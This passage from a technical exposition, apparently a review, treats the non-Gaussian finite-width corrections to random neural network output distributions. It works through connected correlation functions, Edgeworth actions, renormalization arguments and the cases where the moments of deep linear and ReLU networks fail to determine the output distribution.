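G₄ = (1/N²) Σ ⟨vᵢvⱼvₖvₗ⟩ ⟨hᵢ(x₁)hⱼ(x₂)hₖ(x₃)hₗ(x₄)⟩

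Most of the N⁴ terms vanish, because an output weight that occurs only once in a term averages to zero. Halverson sorts the remaining terms into two groups:

1. All four indices agree. There are N such terms, each equal to μ₄⟨h(x₁)h(x₂)h(x₃)h(x₄)⟩.
2. The indices form two pairs, belonging to two different units. Four inputs can pair up in three ways, and each way has N(N − 1) terms. For the pairing of x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, each term equals C_w²⟨h(x₁)h(x₂)⟩⟨h(x₃)h(x₄)⟩.

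C₄ is what remains after subtracting the three products of kernels. Each product cancels the second group except for a fraction 1/N, since N(N − 1)/N² = 1 − 1/N. The result is

C₄ = (1/N) [μ₄⟨h(x₁)h(x₂)h(x₃)h(x₄)⟩ − C_w²(⟨h(x₁)h(x₂)⟩⟨h(x₃)h(x₄)⟩ + the two other pairings)]

This is exact at every width. The easiest mistake is to count N² terms in the second group instead of N(N − 1), which omits the negative part of the correction.

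For ReLU at one input of length 1, with standard normal weights and no biases, ⟨h²⟩ = ½, ⟨h⁴⟩ = 3/2 and μ₄ = 3, so C₄ = (4.5 − 0.75)/N = 3.75/N. Dividing by the squared variance, ¼, gives an excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus the Gaussian value of 3) of 15/N. At N = 50 this is 0.3, and about 0.45% of networks have an output more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. The miscount would give 18/N, or 0.36 at N = 50.

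The Gaussian limit depends on the distribution of the output weights only through its variance, but C₄ also depends on its fourth moment. If the output weights are +1 or −1 with equal probability, μ₄ = 1 and the excess kurtosis of the ReLU network falls from 15/N to 3/N. If the hidden units also take only the values +1 and −1, the excess kurtosis is −2/N, so the tails are lighter than Gaussian.

C₄ can also reveal a dependence that the kernel does not. For a network with one-dimensional inputs and ReLU units without biases, the kernel between the inputs 1 and −1 is zero because no unit is active at both. But C₄(1, 1, −1, −1), which here is the covariance of f(1)² and f(−1)², equals −1/(4N). Every unit that is active at 1 is inactive at −1, so a large output at one input makes a large output at the other less likely.

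### Higher connected functions

Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network Field Theories*, obtain the scaling of all connected functions from one generating function, the logarithm of ⟨exp(Σ Jₖf(xₖ))⟩. Its derivatives with respect to the numbers Jₖ, taken at zero, are the connected correlation functions. If the hidden units are independent, the average factorizes and the logarithm turns the product into a sum of N equal terms. Each of the 2n outputs in a connected 2n-point function also brings a factor 1/√N, so

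C₂ₙ = N × N^(−n) × (connected function of one unit) = N^(1−n) × (connected function of one unit)

The six-point function therefore falls as 1/N² and the eight-point function as 1/N³.

The constants in front of these powers can be large. For the ReLU network above, the connected six-point function at one input, divided by the cube of the variance, is 660/N². At N = 50 this is 0.26, almost as large as the excess kurtosis of 0.3. It still contributes little to the ordinary six-point function, where C₄ has a coefficient of 15. In the same units, the ordinary six-point function is 15 + 15 × 0.3 + 0.26 = 19.76, compared with 15 in the Gaussian limit and 19.5 when only C₄ is added.

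### Two networks with one kernel

Gauss-net and Cos-net are two architectures with the same kernel and very different corrections. For one-dimensional inputs, with every scale in the original definitions set to 1, they are

Gauss-net: f(x) = Σ vᵢ exp(wᵢx + bᵢ − 1 − x²), with v of variance 1/(2N) and b standard normal

Cos-net: f(x) = Σ vᵢ cos(wᵢx + bᵢ), with v of variance 1/N and b uniform between −π and π

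In both, v is normal with mean zero and w is standard normal. The cosine units come from *Building Quantum Field Theories Out of Neurons* (2021), which uses them because their correlation functions stay the same when all inputs are shifted by the same amount.

For Gauss-net, the calculation needs only the average of an exponential, ⟨exp(tz)⟩ = exp(t²/2) for standard normal z. At two inputs the exponents add up to w(x + y) + 2b − 2 − x² − y², and the average over w and b is exp(−½(x − y)²). For Cos-net, averaging a product of two cosines over the phase b leaves ½cos(w(x − y)), and averaging over w gives ½exp(−½(x − y)²). After multiplication by the variances of the output weights, both kernels are

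K(x, y) = ½ exp(−½(x − y)²)

The four-point functions at coincident inputs follow from the general formula. A Gauss-net unit has ⟨h(x)⁴⟩ = exp(½(4x)² + ½ × 4² − 4 − 4x²) = exp(4 + 4x²), while a Cos-net unit has ⟨cos⁴⟩ = 3/8 at every x. Therefore

Gauss-net: C₄ = (3/4N)(exp(4 + 4x²) − 1)

Cos-net: C₄ = (1/N)(3 × 3/8 − 3 × 1/4) = 3/(8N)

| At N = 100 | Gauss-net, x = 0 | Gauss-net, x = 1 | Cos-net, any x |
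|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C₄ | 0.40 | 22.3 | 0.00375 |
| Excess kurtosis | 1.6 | 89 | 0.015 |

The kernel determines the ensemble only in the infinite-width limit. At width 100, Cos-net and Gauss-net have the same kernel, but at x = 1 Cos-net's output is almost Gaussian while Gauss-net's has an excess kurtosis of 89. Gauss-net would need a width of about 600,000 to be as close to Gaussian at x = 1 as Cos-net is at width 100. Its C₄ is larger at x = 2 than at x = 1 by a factor of e¹², or about 160,000. The corrections scale as 1/N at every input for both networks, but no single width makes Gauss-net close to Gaussian at all inputs.

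In simulations of Gauss-net at width 1,000, Halverson and colleagues compared the measured six-point function with two predictions. The prediction from the kernel alone did not match the measurement, but the one that included a correction for the four-point interaction did. The correction came from a quartic term in the action, which one can build from the connected correlation functions.

Two misprints can cause errors when reproducing these numbers. Demirtas and colleagues give the output weights of Gauss-net a variance of 1/N, which gives twice the kernel they state. Halverson's lectures have the right variance but omit the brackets in the exponent of the four-point function. The correct exponent for inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 4 + ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)² − (x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²). As a check, it equals 4 when all inputs are 0 and 8 when all are 1.

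### Deep networks

The formula for independent units no longer applies in a deep network. But, as in the derivation of the deep kernel, normal output weights make the output exactly Gaussian once the last hidden layer is fixed. Its covariance is then

S(x, y) = (C_w/N) Σ hᵢ(x)hᵢ(y)

which varies from network to network. All of the non-Gaussianity comes from this variation:

C₄ = Cov[S(x₁, x₂), S(x₃, x₄)] + the two other pairings

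Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, prove the corresponding formula for every order. The connected 2p-point function is a sum over all ways of pairing the 2p inputs, and each pairing contributes a p-th order connected function of S. The formula holds at any width and depth.

What remains is to find how much S varies. At a single input, let V_l be the variance of S that reaches layer l. The recursion is

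V_(l+1) = (C_w²/N) Var[σ(z)²] + χ² V_l + smaller terms

where z is Gaussian with the variance K^l of layer l. The first term is new randomness, due to averaging over only N units. The second is randomness inherited from earlier layers, where χ is the derivative of K^(l+1) with respect to K^l and measures how strongly the next layer responds to a small change in variance. The fourth connected function at one input is 3V.

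Yaida derived this recursion in 2020 using methods from theoretical physics, and a monograph by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin extended the approach to many other quantities, including changes during training. Hanin then supplied proofs in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022). At fixed depth, the connected 2n-point functions of a deep network are of order N^(1−n), as they are for one hidden layer, even though the units in a deep network are dependent. But the contributions of order 1/Nᵏ often grow with depth as Lᵏ, so the size of the correction depends on the ratio L/N, which Hanin calls the effective depth.

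For ReLU with C_w = 2 and no biases, χ = 1 and the new term is 5/N when the variance is 1. After L hidden layers, V = 5L/N and the excess kurtosis is 15L/N. In a linear network with C_w = 1, the new term is 2/N because a squared standard normal variable has variance 2, so the excess kurtosis is 6L/N.

For tanh, Hanin sets C_w = 1 and C_b = 0, which keeps the variance from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth. The variance falls slowly, as 1/(2L). The new term at each layer, divided by the squared variance, is close to its value in a linear network, but χ is slightly below 1, roughly 1 − 2/l at layer l, which reduces the excess kurtosis to 2L/N. With 20 hidden layers of width 200, the first-order excess kurtosis is 1.5 for ReLU, 0.6 for a linear network and 0.2 for tanh.

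The ratio L/N matters because χ is 1 or tends to 1 in these networks. If biases hold the variance of a tanh network at a fixed positive value, χ stays below 1 by a fixed amount and earlier fluctuations decay geometrically. To first order, V then converges to the new term divided by 1 − χ², so the correction remains of order 1/N at any depth.

The first-order result fails when L/N is not small. For a ReLU network with 20 hidden layers of width 100, it gives an excess kurtosis of 3, while the exact formula from the previous section gives 4.96. With 100 layers, the first-order result is 15, far below the exact value. Every order in 1/N then contributes at the same scale, so also calculating C₆ would not fix the result. For a ReLU network at one input, the product of random factors from the previous section gives the distribution directly. Hanin conjectured that other suitably tuned networks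 also have a limiting distribution that depends only on L/N and the nonlinearity.

With several inputs, V becomes a table of covariances between the entries of S. Nica and Ortmann derive a recursion for this table with the same two parts as before. The new part is the covariance of σ(z)σ(z′) for different pairs of inputs, divided by N. The inherited part is the old table multiplied on both sides by the derivatives of the kernel recursion. The kernel also has a correction of order 1/N, which comes from averaging the nonlinear part of its recursion over the fluctuations of S. For ReLU networks, the required Gaussian averages reduce to integrals over angles, which Nica and Ortmann evaluate numerically.

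They also solve the linear network exactly for any number of inputs, which reveals an effect that the first-order recursion misses. For two perpendicular inputs whose outputs have variance 1, the recursion gives zero covariance between the squares of two different output units, one evaluated at each input. But the layers of a deep linear network stretch or shrink both inputs partly in common, and with 32 layers of width 32, the exact covariance is 1.56. Simulations of 65,536 networks agree with the exact solution.

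At finite width, the outputs of a single network are also dependent. Two output units have zero covariance, but their squares are positively correlated because both units share the same random S. For a ReLU network with four hidden layers of width 64, the correlation between the squares is 0.115 at a single input.

At fixed depth, C₄ accounts for most of the error of the Gaussian approximation. Nica and Ortmann prove that a Gaussian with the correct finite-width covariance has an error of order 1/N in total variation, and that including C₄ reduces the error to order 1/N². Their result holds for finitely many inputs if the matrix of kernel values is invertible at each layer. Celli extends the expansion to any order in 1/N and gives matching lower bounds.

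### Dependent parameters at infinite width

The N^(1−n) scaling for one hidden layer relied on independent units. Demirtas and colleagues treat dependence between units as a second source of non-Gaussianity, whose strength α can be varied separately from N. Their simplest example is the last layer of a network at one fixed input, f = (1/√N) Σ aᵢhᵢ, with independent standard normal weights aᵢ. With probability 1 − α, the hidden values hᵢ are independent and standard normal. With probability α, they share a random shift H, so that hᵢ = H + εᵢ, where H and all the εᵢ are independent and standard normal.

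Given the hidden values, f is Gaussian with variance s, the average of the hᵢ². Without the shift, ⟨s⟩ = 1 and ⟨s²⟩ = 1 + 2/N. With it, ⟨s⟩ = 2 and ⟨s²⟩ = 6 + 6/N, because s tends to 1 + H² and stays random however many units there are. Since ⟨f⁴⟩ = 3⟨s²⟩, the variance of f is 1 + α and its fourth connected function is

C₄ = 3⟨s²⟩ − 3⟨s⟩² = 9α − 3α² + (6 + 12α)/N

Demirtas and colleagues report these values. The joint density printed in their paper differs from the construction above because it centres each hᵢ on H/2, so anyone simulating the example should use the construction instead.

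At α = 0.1 and infinite width, the excess kurtosis is 0.87/1.21 = 0.72. A network with independent units would have the same excess kurtosis only at a width of about 8. Widening the network from 100 units to infinity lowers the excess kurtosis only from 0.78 to 0.72.

Because C₄ has the form A + B/N, measuring it at two widths can separate the two terms. In this example C₄ is 0.942 at N = 100 and 0.906 at N = 200, so A = 2 × 0.906 − 0.942 = 0.87. A network with independent units would give A = 0.

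Demirtas and colleagues point out that the effect on a connected function of dependence between parameters, controlled by α, can shrink with N, stay constant or diverge, depending on how the coupling scales. Their coupled version of Cos-net multiplies the density of the hidden weights by exp(−α(Σwᵢ²)²/N²), up to normalization. For small α this changes the kernel by order α/N and C₄ by order α/N², so the Gaussian process limit is unchanged. The main text and the appendix give different kernel formulas for this case, and both include a nonzero correction to the variance at a single input. That correction must be zero, because a cosine with a uniform phase has mean square ½ whatever its weight is.

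According to Demirtas and colleagues, parameters usually become dependent on one another during training. One can also deliberately make them dependent to produce a chosen interaction at infinite width.

Parameters with very unequal scales are a third source. Demirtas and colleagues consider an infinite sum in which unit j carries the factor exp(−j²/s²), where j runs over all integers and s is fixed. The units are independent, but only those with |j| up to about s contribute much. If unit j has the factor cⱼ, the sum has the same excess kurtosis as an ordinary network of width (Σcⱼ²)²/Σcⱼ⁴. This effective width is √π s here, or 17.7 for s = 10. With ReLU units the excess kurtosis is 15/17.7 = 0.85, even though there are infinitely many units.

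### How many draws a measurement needs

The direct way to measure C₄ is to draw M networks, average the product of four outputs and subtract the products of measured kernels. In a wide network, these two terms nearly cancel. For a ReLU network of width 1,000 whose output y has variance 1, ⟨y⁴⟩ is 3.015 and the subtracted term is 3, which leaves a C₄ of 0.015.

A better estimate of the excess kurtosis at one input is the sample average of y⁴ − 6y² + 3, where y is the output divided by its known standard deviation. This polynomial's expected value is exactly the excess kurtosis, and its variance is about 24 for nearly Gaussian outputs. Averaging y⁴ − 3 gives the same expected value, but the variance of y⁴ − 3 is about 96, so it takes four times as many draws to reach the same precision. The better estimate is also less sensitive to small errors in the standard deviation, because their first-order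 effects cancel. This is useful in deep networks, where the variance given by the infinite-width kernel has an error of order 1/N.

The standard error is √(24/M). With 10,000 draws it is 0.049, more than three times the signal at width 1,000. For a standard error of 10% of the signal 15/N, one needs

M ≈ 24 / (0.1 × 15/N)² ≈ 10.7N²

which is 11 million networks at N = 1,000. Cos-net at width 100 has the same excess kurtosis of 0.015 and needs about as many. At N = 50 the formula gives 27,000 ReLU networks, but the outputs are far enough from Gaussian to raise the variance from 24 to 53, and the true requirement is about 59,000. Higher orders are far worse. The six-point signal of 660/N² must stand out against a variance of 720, which at N = 1,000 requires more than 10¹¹ networks for the same relative precision. To show the density of one neuron at width 100, Nica and Ortmann drew 16.8 million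 samples for each depth.

Most of this noise comes from the output weights, and when these are normal one can average over them exactly. The excess kurtosis at one input equals 3Var(S)/⟨S⟩², so one only needs to calculate S for each network and take the sample variance. For a wide network of moderate depth, S is itself nearly Gaussian, and the relative error of its sample variance is about √(2/M). About 200 networks then give 10% precision at any large width, whereas without this averaging one would need 11 million at width 1,000. With one hidden layer, sampling single units takes even less computation, because the general formula for C₄ involves averages over only one unit. For ReLU, about 2,400 units give the same precision.

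All of these estimates assume that the hidden units do not have extreme tails, but those of Gauss-net do. At x = 1, half of ⟨h⁴⟩ comes from units with w + b above 8, which make up about one in 130 million. Ten thousand networks of width 100 contain only a million units, so a simulation of that size will almost certainly include none of these rare units and will usually give a C₄ far below 22.3, with a misleadingly small error bar.

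## Recovering the density over functions from its correlations

Some questions, such as how probable one set of outputs is compared with another, require the density over functions, not just the averages that correlation functions provide. For a Gaussian process, inverting the kernel gives the density. Close to a Gaussian process, the connected correlation functions give successive corrections to the action. This procedure fails far from a Gaussian process, and in some deep networks even all the correlation functions at an input do not determine the density there.

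### Inverting the kernel

For a zero-mean Gaussian process, the inverse of the kernel table K gives the quadratic action S. The density of the function's values at k inputs is e^(−S) divided by (2π)^(k/2) √det K.

Take an infinitely wide ReLU network at two perpendicular inputs of length 1, with C_w = 1, standard normal hidden weights and no biases. The table has rows (0.5, 0.159) and (0.159, 0.5), and its determinant is 0.225. The inverse has rows (2.226, −0.708) and (−0.708, 2.226), so

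S = 1.113(y₁² + y₂²) − 0.708y₁y₂

The density is 0.336 at (0, 0), and the outputs (1, 1) are e^1.417 = 4.1 times as probable as (1, −1).

The table of correlations has no inverse when the outputs obey an exact linear relation, as they do for random lines through the origin. ReLU networks without biases have the same problem at positive one-dimensional inputs, where every unit is linear and f(2) = 2f(1). The remedy is to drop the redundant input, calculate the density at the remaining one, and state the relation separately. Adding a small number to the diagonal also makes the table invertible, but gives the density of the outputs plus noise.

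A nearly singular table is riskier than a singular one because the computer still returns an answer. For two unit inputs one degree apart, the off-diagonal entry is 0.499924 and the inverse has entries of about 6,600. Raising the off-diagonal entry by 0.0001 makes the determinant negative, so e^(−S) grows without limit along y₁ = −y₂. Estimating all entries from the same sampled hidden units prevents negative eigenvalues, but the inverse can still have large errors.

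For whole functions, the inverse kernel satisfies ∫ K⁻¹(x, y)K(y, z) dy = δ(x − z). If the kernel depends only on x − y, one can find its inverse by taking the reciprocal of its Fourier transform and transforming back. A kernel with transform 1/(p² + m²) has the inverse −∇² + m², which gives the action of a free field of mass m. This action is local, meaning that each term involves f and its derivatives at a single input. The kernel ½exp(−½(x − y)²) of Cos-net and Gauss-net has the inverse √(2/π) exp(−½ d²/dx²), which contains derivatives of arbitrarily high order. Demirtas and colleagues give the prefactor as 2, which is too large by a factor of √(2π).

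### The Edgeworth expansion

Away from the Gaussian limit, the Edgeworth expansion approximates a density by a Gaussian multiplied by a polynomial, with coefficients built from the connected correlation functions. Consider one output y with variance s and a symmetric distribution. The logarithm of ⟨e^(Jy)⟩ is sJ²/2 + C₄J⁴/4! + C₆J⁶/6! + …, where C₄ and C₆ are the connected four- and six-point functions at that input. Replacing J by iJ and taking a Fourier transform recovers the density. In that transform each power of J acts as a derivative with respect to y, so

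p(y) = exp[(C₄/4!) d⁴/dy⁴ + (C₆/6!) d⁶/dy⁶ + …] g(y)

where g is the Gaussian density with variance s. To first order in C₄ this gives

p(y) ≈ g(y) [1 + (C₄/24)(y⁴/s⁴ − 6y²/s³ + 3/s²)]

and minus its logarithm, again to first order, is the action

S = (1/(2s) + C₄/(4s³)) y² − (C₄/(24s⁴)) y⁴

Demirtas and colleagues apply this to the sum of N uniform variables on (−½, ½), divided by √N. Here s = 1/12 and C₄ = −1/(120N), so S = (6 − 18/(5N))y² + (36/(5N))y⁴. For N = 3, the product form gives a density of 1.313 at zero, compared with the exact value of 1.299 and the Gaussian value of 1.382.

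If the quartic term in the action S is negative, e^(−S) has an infinite integral and cannot be normalized. For example, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width 50, scaled to variance 1 at one input, has C₄ = 0.3 and therefore S = 0.575y² − 0.0125y⁴, which decreases beyond |y| = 4.8. In any one-hidden-layer network with normal output weights, C₄ at a single input cannot be negative, so the integral is infinite whenever C₄ is not zero. The product form instead integrates to one, and it is nowhere negative as long as the excess kurtosis lies between 0 and 4. For the width-50 network, it puts 0.47% of outputs beyond three standard deviations, compared with 0.45% in the actual network and 0.27% for a Gaussian.

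### Turning correlation functions into couplings

A coupling is the coefficient of a term beyond the quadratic in the action. When there are several inputs, it is a function of them. Physicists normally calculate connected correlation functions from the couplings with Feynman diagrams, in which vertices stand for couplings and lines for kernels. Demirtas and colleagues noticed that the Edgeworth expansion has the same algebraic form, with couplings and connected correlation functions exchanged. The coupling with r inputs is a sum over connected diagrams with r external ends, in which vertices stand for connected correlation functions and lines for inverse kernels. Each diagram carries a symmetry factor and an overall minus sign.

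On finitely many inputs the leading diagram is short to write. Let ỹ = K⁻¹y be the outputs multiplied by the inverse table. The quartic term is

S₄ = −(1/4!) Σ C₄(x_a, x_b, x_c, x_d) ỹ_a ỹ_b ỹ_c ỹ_d

and the same vertex with two of its ends joined adds ¼ Σ C₄(x_a, x_b, x_c, x_d)(K⁻¹)_ab ỹ_c ỹ_d to the quadratic term. Demirtas and colleagues write that the sum over ways of attaching the inputs cancels the 1/4!. That would make the coupling 24 times too large, and their own example with uniform variables correctly keeps the factor.

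For a network with one hidden layer and independent units, C₄ is of order 1/N and C₆ is of order 1/N², so the first correction is the quartic term, of order 1/N. A sextic term appears at the next order. For one output of variance 1, its coefficient is −C₆/720 + C₄²/72, where the second part comes from two four-point vertices joined by a line. With the ReLU values C₄ = 15/N and C₆ = 660/N², the coefficient is +2.2/N², so at this order the action rises again at large y.

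This ordering disappears if the non-Gaussianity comes only from dependent parameters at infinite width. All connected functions can then be proportional to the same small number α, and each contributes to every coupling at first order. Demirtas and colleagues conclude that no finite number of terms approximates such an action unless further structure suppresses the remaining terms.

### Why the quartic term is usually non-local

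A local quartic term, λ∫f(x)⁴ dx, produces to first order

C₄(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = −24λ ∫ K(x₁, x)K(x₂, x)K(x₃, x)K(x₄, x) dx

If the kernel decays with distance, this vanishes when two of the inputs move far away from the other two. But the C₄ of Cos-net, with two inputs at 0 and two at s, rises from 3/(8N) at s = 0 to 1/(2N) as s grows, even though the kernel between 0 and s falls to zero. Each cosine unit oscillates along the whole input axis, so a network with large output weights tends to have large outputs everywhere. The quartic term that Demirtas and colleagues derive for Cos-net therefore multiplies outputs at four separate inputs.

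Field theorists use the term "cluster decomposition" for the decay of connected functions at large separation. Output weights of +1 or −1 would remove the long-range correlation above, but C₄ at the inputs 0, 1, s and s + 1 would still tend to 0.05/N as s grows. *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width* finds that an ensemble with finitely many parameters generically violates either cluster decomposition or another standard property, such as reflection positivity, which a random field needs to define a quantum theory.

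### The experiments of 2020

Halverson and colleagues tested the quartic action on three architectures with one hidden layer: Gauss-net, ReLU-net and Erf-net, which uses the error function. They drew 10⁷ networks at each of ten widths from 2 to 1,000, in 100 runs of 100,000. The measured two-point functions agreed with the kernels to within sampling noise at every width. The deviations of the four- and six-point functions from their Gaussian values fell as 1/N, where N is the width, until they were smaller than the noise. The connected six-point function fell as 1/N² for Gauss-net and ReLU-net, and was too small to detect for Erf-net.

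To fit a coupling, they assumed a local term λ∫f(x)⁴ dx and solved for λ at each combination of four inputs:

λ = [K₁₂K₃₄ + K₁₃K₂₄ + K₁₄K₂₃ − G₄] / (24 ∫ K(x₁, x)K(x₂, x)K(x₃, x)K(x₄, x) dx)

The kernels in the integral leave out the output bias. For ReLU-net and Erf-net the integral diverges, so x was restricted to |x| ≤ Λ, with the cutoff Λ set to 100,000. The values of λ hardly varied between combinations, and their average was used to predict the six-point function at the same width.

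| | Gauss-net | ReLU-net | Erf-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six inputs, from … to … | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.002 to 0.012 |
| Width in the six-point test | 1,000 | 20 | 5 |
| Average error on new four-point functions, constant λ | 0.0145% | 0.0035% | 0.030% |

The paper gives the six-point results only as plots, in which the quartic correction works for ReLU-net and Erf-net as well as for Gauss-net. Direct calculation shows that for ReLU-net at width 20, the Gaussian part accounts for 54% of the exact six-point function, and adding the quartic contribution raises this to 94%. For Gauss-net near x = 0, the calculated figures are 94% and 98%. The Gaussian part accounts for more in Gauss-net because the output bias doubles the variance without adding any non-Gaussianity. The missing 2% is also hard to see in a simulation because half of Gauss-net's ⟨h⁶⟩ comes from extreme units so rare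 that the sample of 10¹⁰ units includes only about ten of them.

The experiments confirm how a four-point function contributes to a six-point function. They provide much less evidence about whether the coupling is local or constant, because the inputs were so similar. ReLU-net had no biases and only positive inputs, so all six outputs were multiples of one random number. The Gauss-net kernel changes by only 0.02% over its whole range of inputs. The last row of the table is from a second test that fitted λ on one set of inputs and predicted C₄ on another. The two sets differed only by a factor of √2, and the errors are so far below the sampling noise that the two runs probably shared their random draws.

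Halverson and colleagues also conjectured that couplings are constant or nearly constant when the kernel depends only on the difference of the inputs. Gauss-net has such a kernel and its λ was nearly constant, but λ was also nearly constant for the other two networks, whose kernels lack this symmetry. A second misprint, a missing minus sign in the equation behind the paper's table of fitted couplings, matters to anyone reusing the fits. The table lists positive constants, whereas the formula for λ above gives a negative number when C₄ is positive.

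### What the renormalization argument establishes

The cutoff Λ is arbitrary, so predictions must not depend on it. Halverson and colleagues imposed this condition and obtained an equation for how λ changes with Λ, an example of a renormalization group flow. For ReLU-net with d-dimensional inputs, λ is proportional to Λ^(−(d+4)), and the slopes measured for d = 1, 2 and 3 agree with this. A sextic coupling would shrink faster, as Λ^(−(d+6)), so they argued that the sextic term can be ignored at a large cutoff. This leaves a "minimal" action with a single number beyond the kernel. In their account, wider networks have more parameters but simpler function densities, because the remaining coupling falls as 1/N.

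Only a large width justifies dropping the sextic term. Raising the cutoff Λ shrinks the sextic coupling, but the integral that multiplies it grows as Λ^(d+6), which exactly offsets the decrease. The term's contribution to the connected six-point function is therefore the same at every cutoff. In ReLU-net at width 20, it is 6% of the six-point function. The density is "simple" only in the sense that few numbers specify it, and a typical function drawn from it need not be simple.

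Later work keeps the idea about width but loosens the comparison with physics. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) treats the infinite-width limit as a fixed point of the flow and finite width as a perturbation around it. It distinguishes complexity in parameter space, which grows with width, from complexity in function space, which can fall. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Maiti, with the 2020 paper, treats width as a control parameter that selects a regime and does not claim that networks are strictly renormalizable. In its account, renormalization requires a direction along which fine detail can be discarded, and width does not provide one.

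### When the expansion stops being useful

Errors can be large even when the couplings are small, because the factors that multiply 1/N can be very large. In deep networks the relevant factor is the depth L, and the ratio L/N controls the expansion, according to both Hanin and *The edge of chaos* (2021).

In networks with one hidden layer, the inputs themselves can hinder convergence of the expansion in 1/N, where N is the width. In *Viability of perturbative expansion for quantum field theories on neurons*, Sen and Vaidya (2025) examined cosine networks built to reproduce a field theory with a local quartic interaction. Even after re-expressing the results in terms of measured quantities, they found corrections of order 1/N multiplied by powers of Λξ, where Λ limits the frequencies of the cosines and ξ is the distance over which outputs remain correlated. The width therefore has to be large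 compared with these powers, and they proposed a modified architecture to improve convergence.

In *Optimal Architecture and Fundamental Bounds in Neural Network Field Theory*, Zhang (2026) traced much of the problem to how frequencies and amplitudes are distributed, which the kernel does not fully determine. The kernel of a cosine network depends only on the probability of each frequency times the squared amplitude of units with that frequency. The same kernel therefore results from drawing frequencies uniformly up to the cutoff and giving high frequencies small amplitudes, as earlier work did, or from drawing frequencies in proportion to the kernel's Fourier transform and making all amplitudes equal. For two-dimensional inputs and a cutoff of 100/ξ, Zhang's formulas give an excess kurtosis at one input of about 342/N for the first choice and −1.5/N for the second.

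In simulations of 10⁸ networks at widths of 30, 50 and 100, the first choice gave four-point functions that were wrong by orders of magnitude. Fitting a straight line in 1/N and extrapolating to 1/N = 0 recovered the infinite-width value, within error bars, for all 50 input arrangements that Zhang tried. The extrapolation does not solve the problem at long distances, because beyond ξ the Gaussian prediction decays faster than the finite-width error. The relative error therefore grows exponentially with distance, even for the better choice.

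### Exact distributions at a single input

For linear and ReLU networks with normal weights and no biases, the exact distribution of the output at a single input is known at every width and depth. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derived it in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks* (2021), as did Noci, Bachmann and colleagues in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021).

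The linear case follows from the random factors already used for the kurtosis of deep networks, by which each layer rescales its incoming signals. With L hidden layers of width N, and variance 1,

y = z r₁ r₂ … r_L

where z is standard normal and each Nr² is a sum of N squared standard normal variables. The density of such a product is a Meijer G-function, a family of special functions that includes exponentials and Bessel functions. For one hidden layer of width 2 it reduces to exp(−√2|y|)/√2. The exact action is then √2|y|, which has a corner at zero that no polynomial action can reproduce.

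A ReLU layer adds a random number of active units. Each unit is active with probability ½, independently of the others, and a layer with k active units acts like a linear layer of width k. The output distribution is therefore a mixture of linear ones. With one hidden layer of width 2 and C_w = 2, there are zero, one or two active units with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and for an input of length 1

p(y) = ¼δ(y) + K₀(|y|)/(2π) + ⅛e^(−|y|)

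This density has variance 1 and kurtosis 10.5, which matches the earlier formula 3(1 + 5/N). A quarter of these networks output exactly zero, which gives the density a delta function that an ordinary action cannot represent. With L hidden layers of width N, the probability of a zero output is 1 − (1 − 2^(−N))^L, or about 0.5% for five layers of width 10.

The tails of the output distribution grow heavier with depth. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues had already bounded them in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2019). In the exact distributions, the probability of a very large output falls roughly as exp(−c|y|^(2/(L+1))), which is Gaussian for L = 0, exponential for L = 1 and slower than exponential from L = 2. The effect is clearest in linear networks of width one, where the output at x = 1 is a product of L + 1 standard normal weights and has variance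 1 at every depth. The probability of an output beyond ±5 is about one in 1.7 million for a single weight, 0.22% for two and 0.58% for three. In networks of large width N, the same tail shape appears only beyond about √N standard deviations, which is 10 for N = 100.

Noci and colleagues also showed that as depth grows, the moments (the averages of powers of y) approach those of a normal variable with a log-normal random scale. This does not by itself prove that the distributions converge, because different distributions with such heavy tails can have the same moments.

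### When the correlation functions do not fix the density

At a single input, the correlation functions are the moments ⟨yⁿ⟩. The classical moment problem is whether these moments determine the distribution. They do whenever ⟨e^(Jy)⟩ is finite for all small J. The product of two independent standard normal variables satisfies this condition, since ⟨e^(Jy)⟩ = 1/√(1 − J²) for |J| < 1.

The product of three does not. This is the output at x = 1 of a linear network with three weight layers and width one. All its moments are finite (the second, fourth and sixth are 1, 27 and 3,375), but ⟨e^(Jy)⟩ is infinite for every J except zero. Let p be its density and define

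q(y) = p(y) + 0.4 exp(−2|y|^(2/3)) cos(2√3 |y|^(2/3))

Every moment of the added term is zero. The odd ones vanish by symmetry. For the even ones, set b = 2 + 2√3i, so that the added term is the real part of 0.4 exp(−b|y|^(2/3)), and use

∫₀^∞ y^(2n) exp(−b y^(2/3)) dy = (3/2) Γ(3n + 3/2) b^(−(3n+3/2))

Since b has phase π/3, the right-hand side has phase −(n + ½)π, so its real part is zero for every n. For n = 0, this means q still integrates to one.

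We still need to check that q is never negative. For large |y|, p falls as exp(−(3/2)|y|^(2/3)) up to a power of |y|, more slowly than the added term. Numerically, p is larger than 0.5 exp(−2|y|^(2/3)) at every y, so q is positive everywhere. The two densities have identical moments of all orders, but the probability of an output within 0.3 of zero is 0.60 under p and 0.69 under q.

By a theorem of Krein, a positive density with finite moments shares them with other distributions if the integral of −log p(y)/(1 + y²) over all y is finite. Here −log p grows only as |y|^(2/3), so the integral converges and the moments do not determine the distribution. Berg proved in *The cube of a normal distribution is indeterminate* (1988) that the moments of the cube of a normal variable also fail to determine its distribution. Stoyanov, Lin and DasGupta treat powers and products together in *Hamburger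 moment problem for powers and products of random variables* (2014).

The construction works whenever the tail exponent 2/(L + 1) is below 1, so it covers linear and ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers, normal weights and no biases, at every finite width. The moments do determine the distribution for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and normal weights. They also determine it for tanh networks of any depth with normal output weights, because the last hidden units are bounded and the output has Gaussian tails. Both results extend to several inputs, because a joint distribution is determined by its moments if each single-input distribution is (Petersen, 1982).

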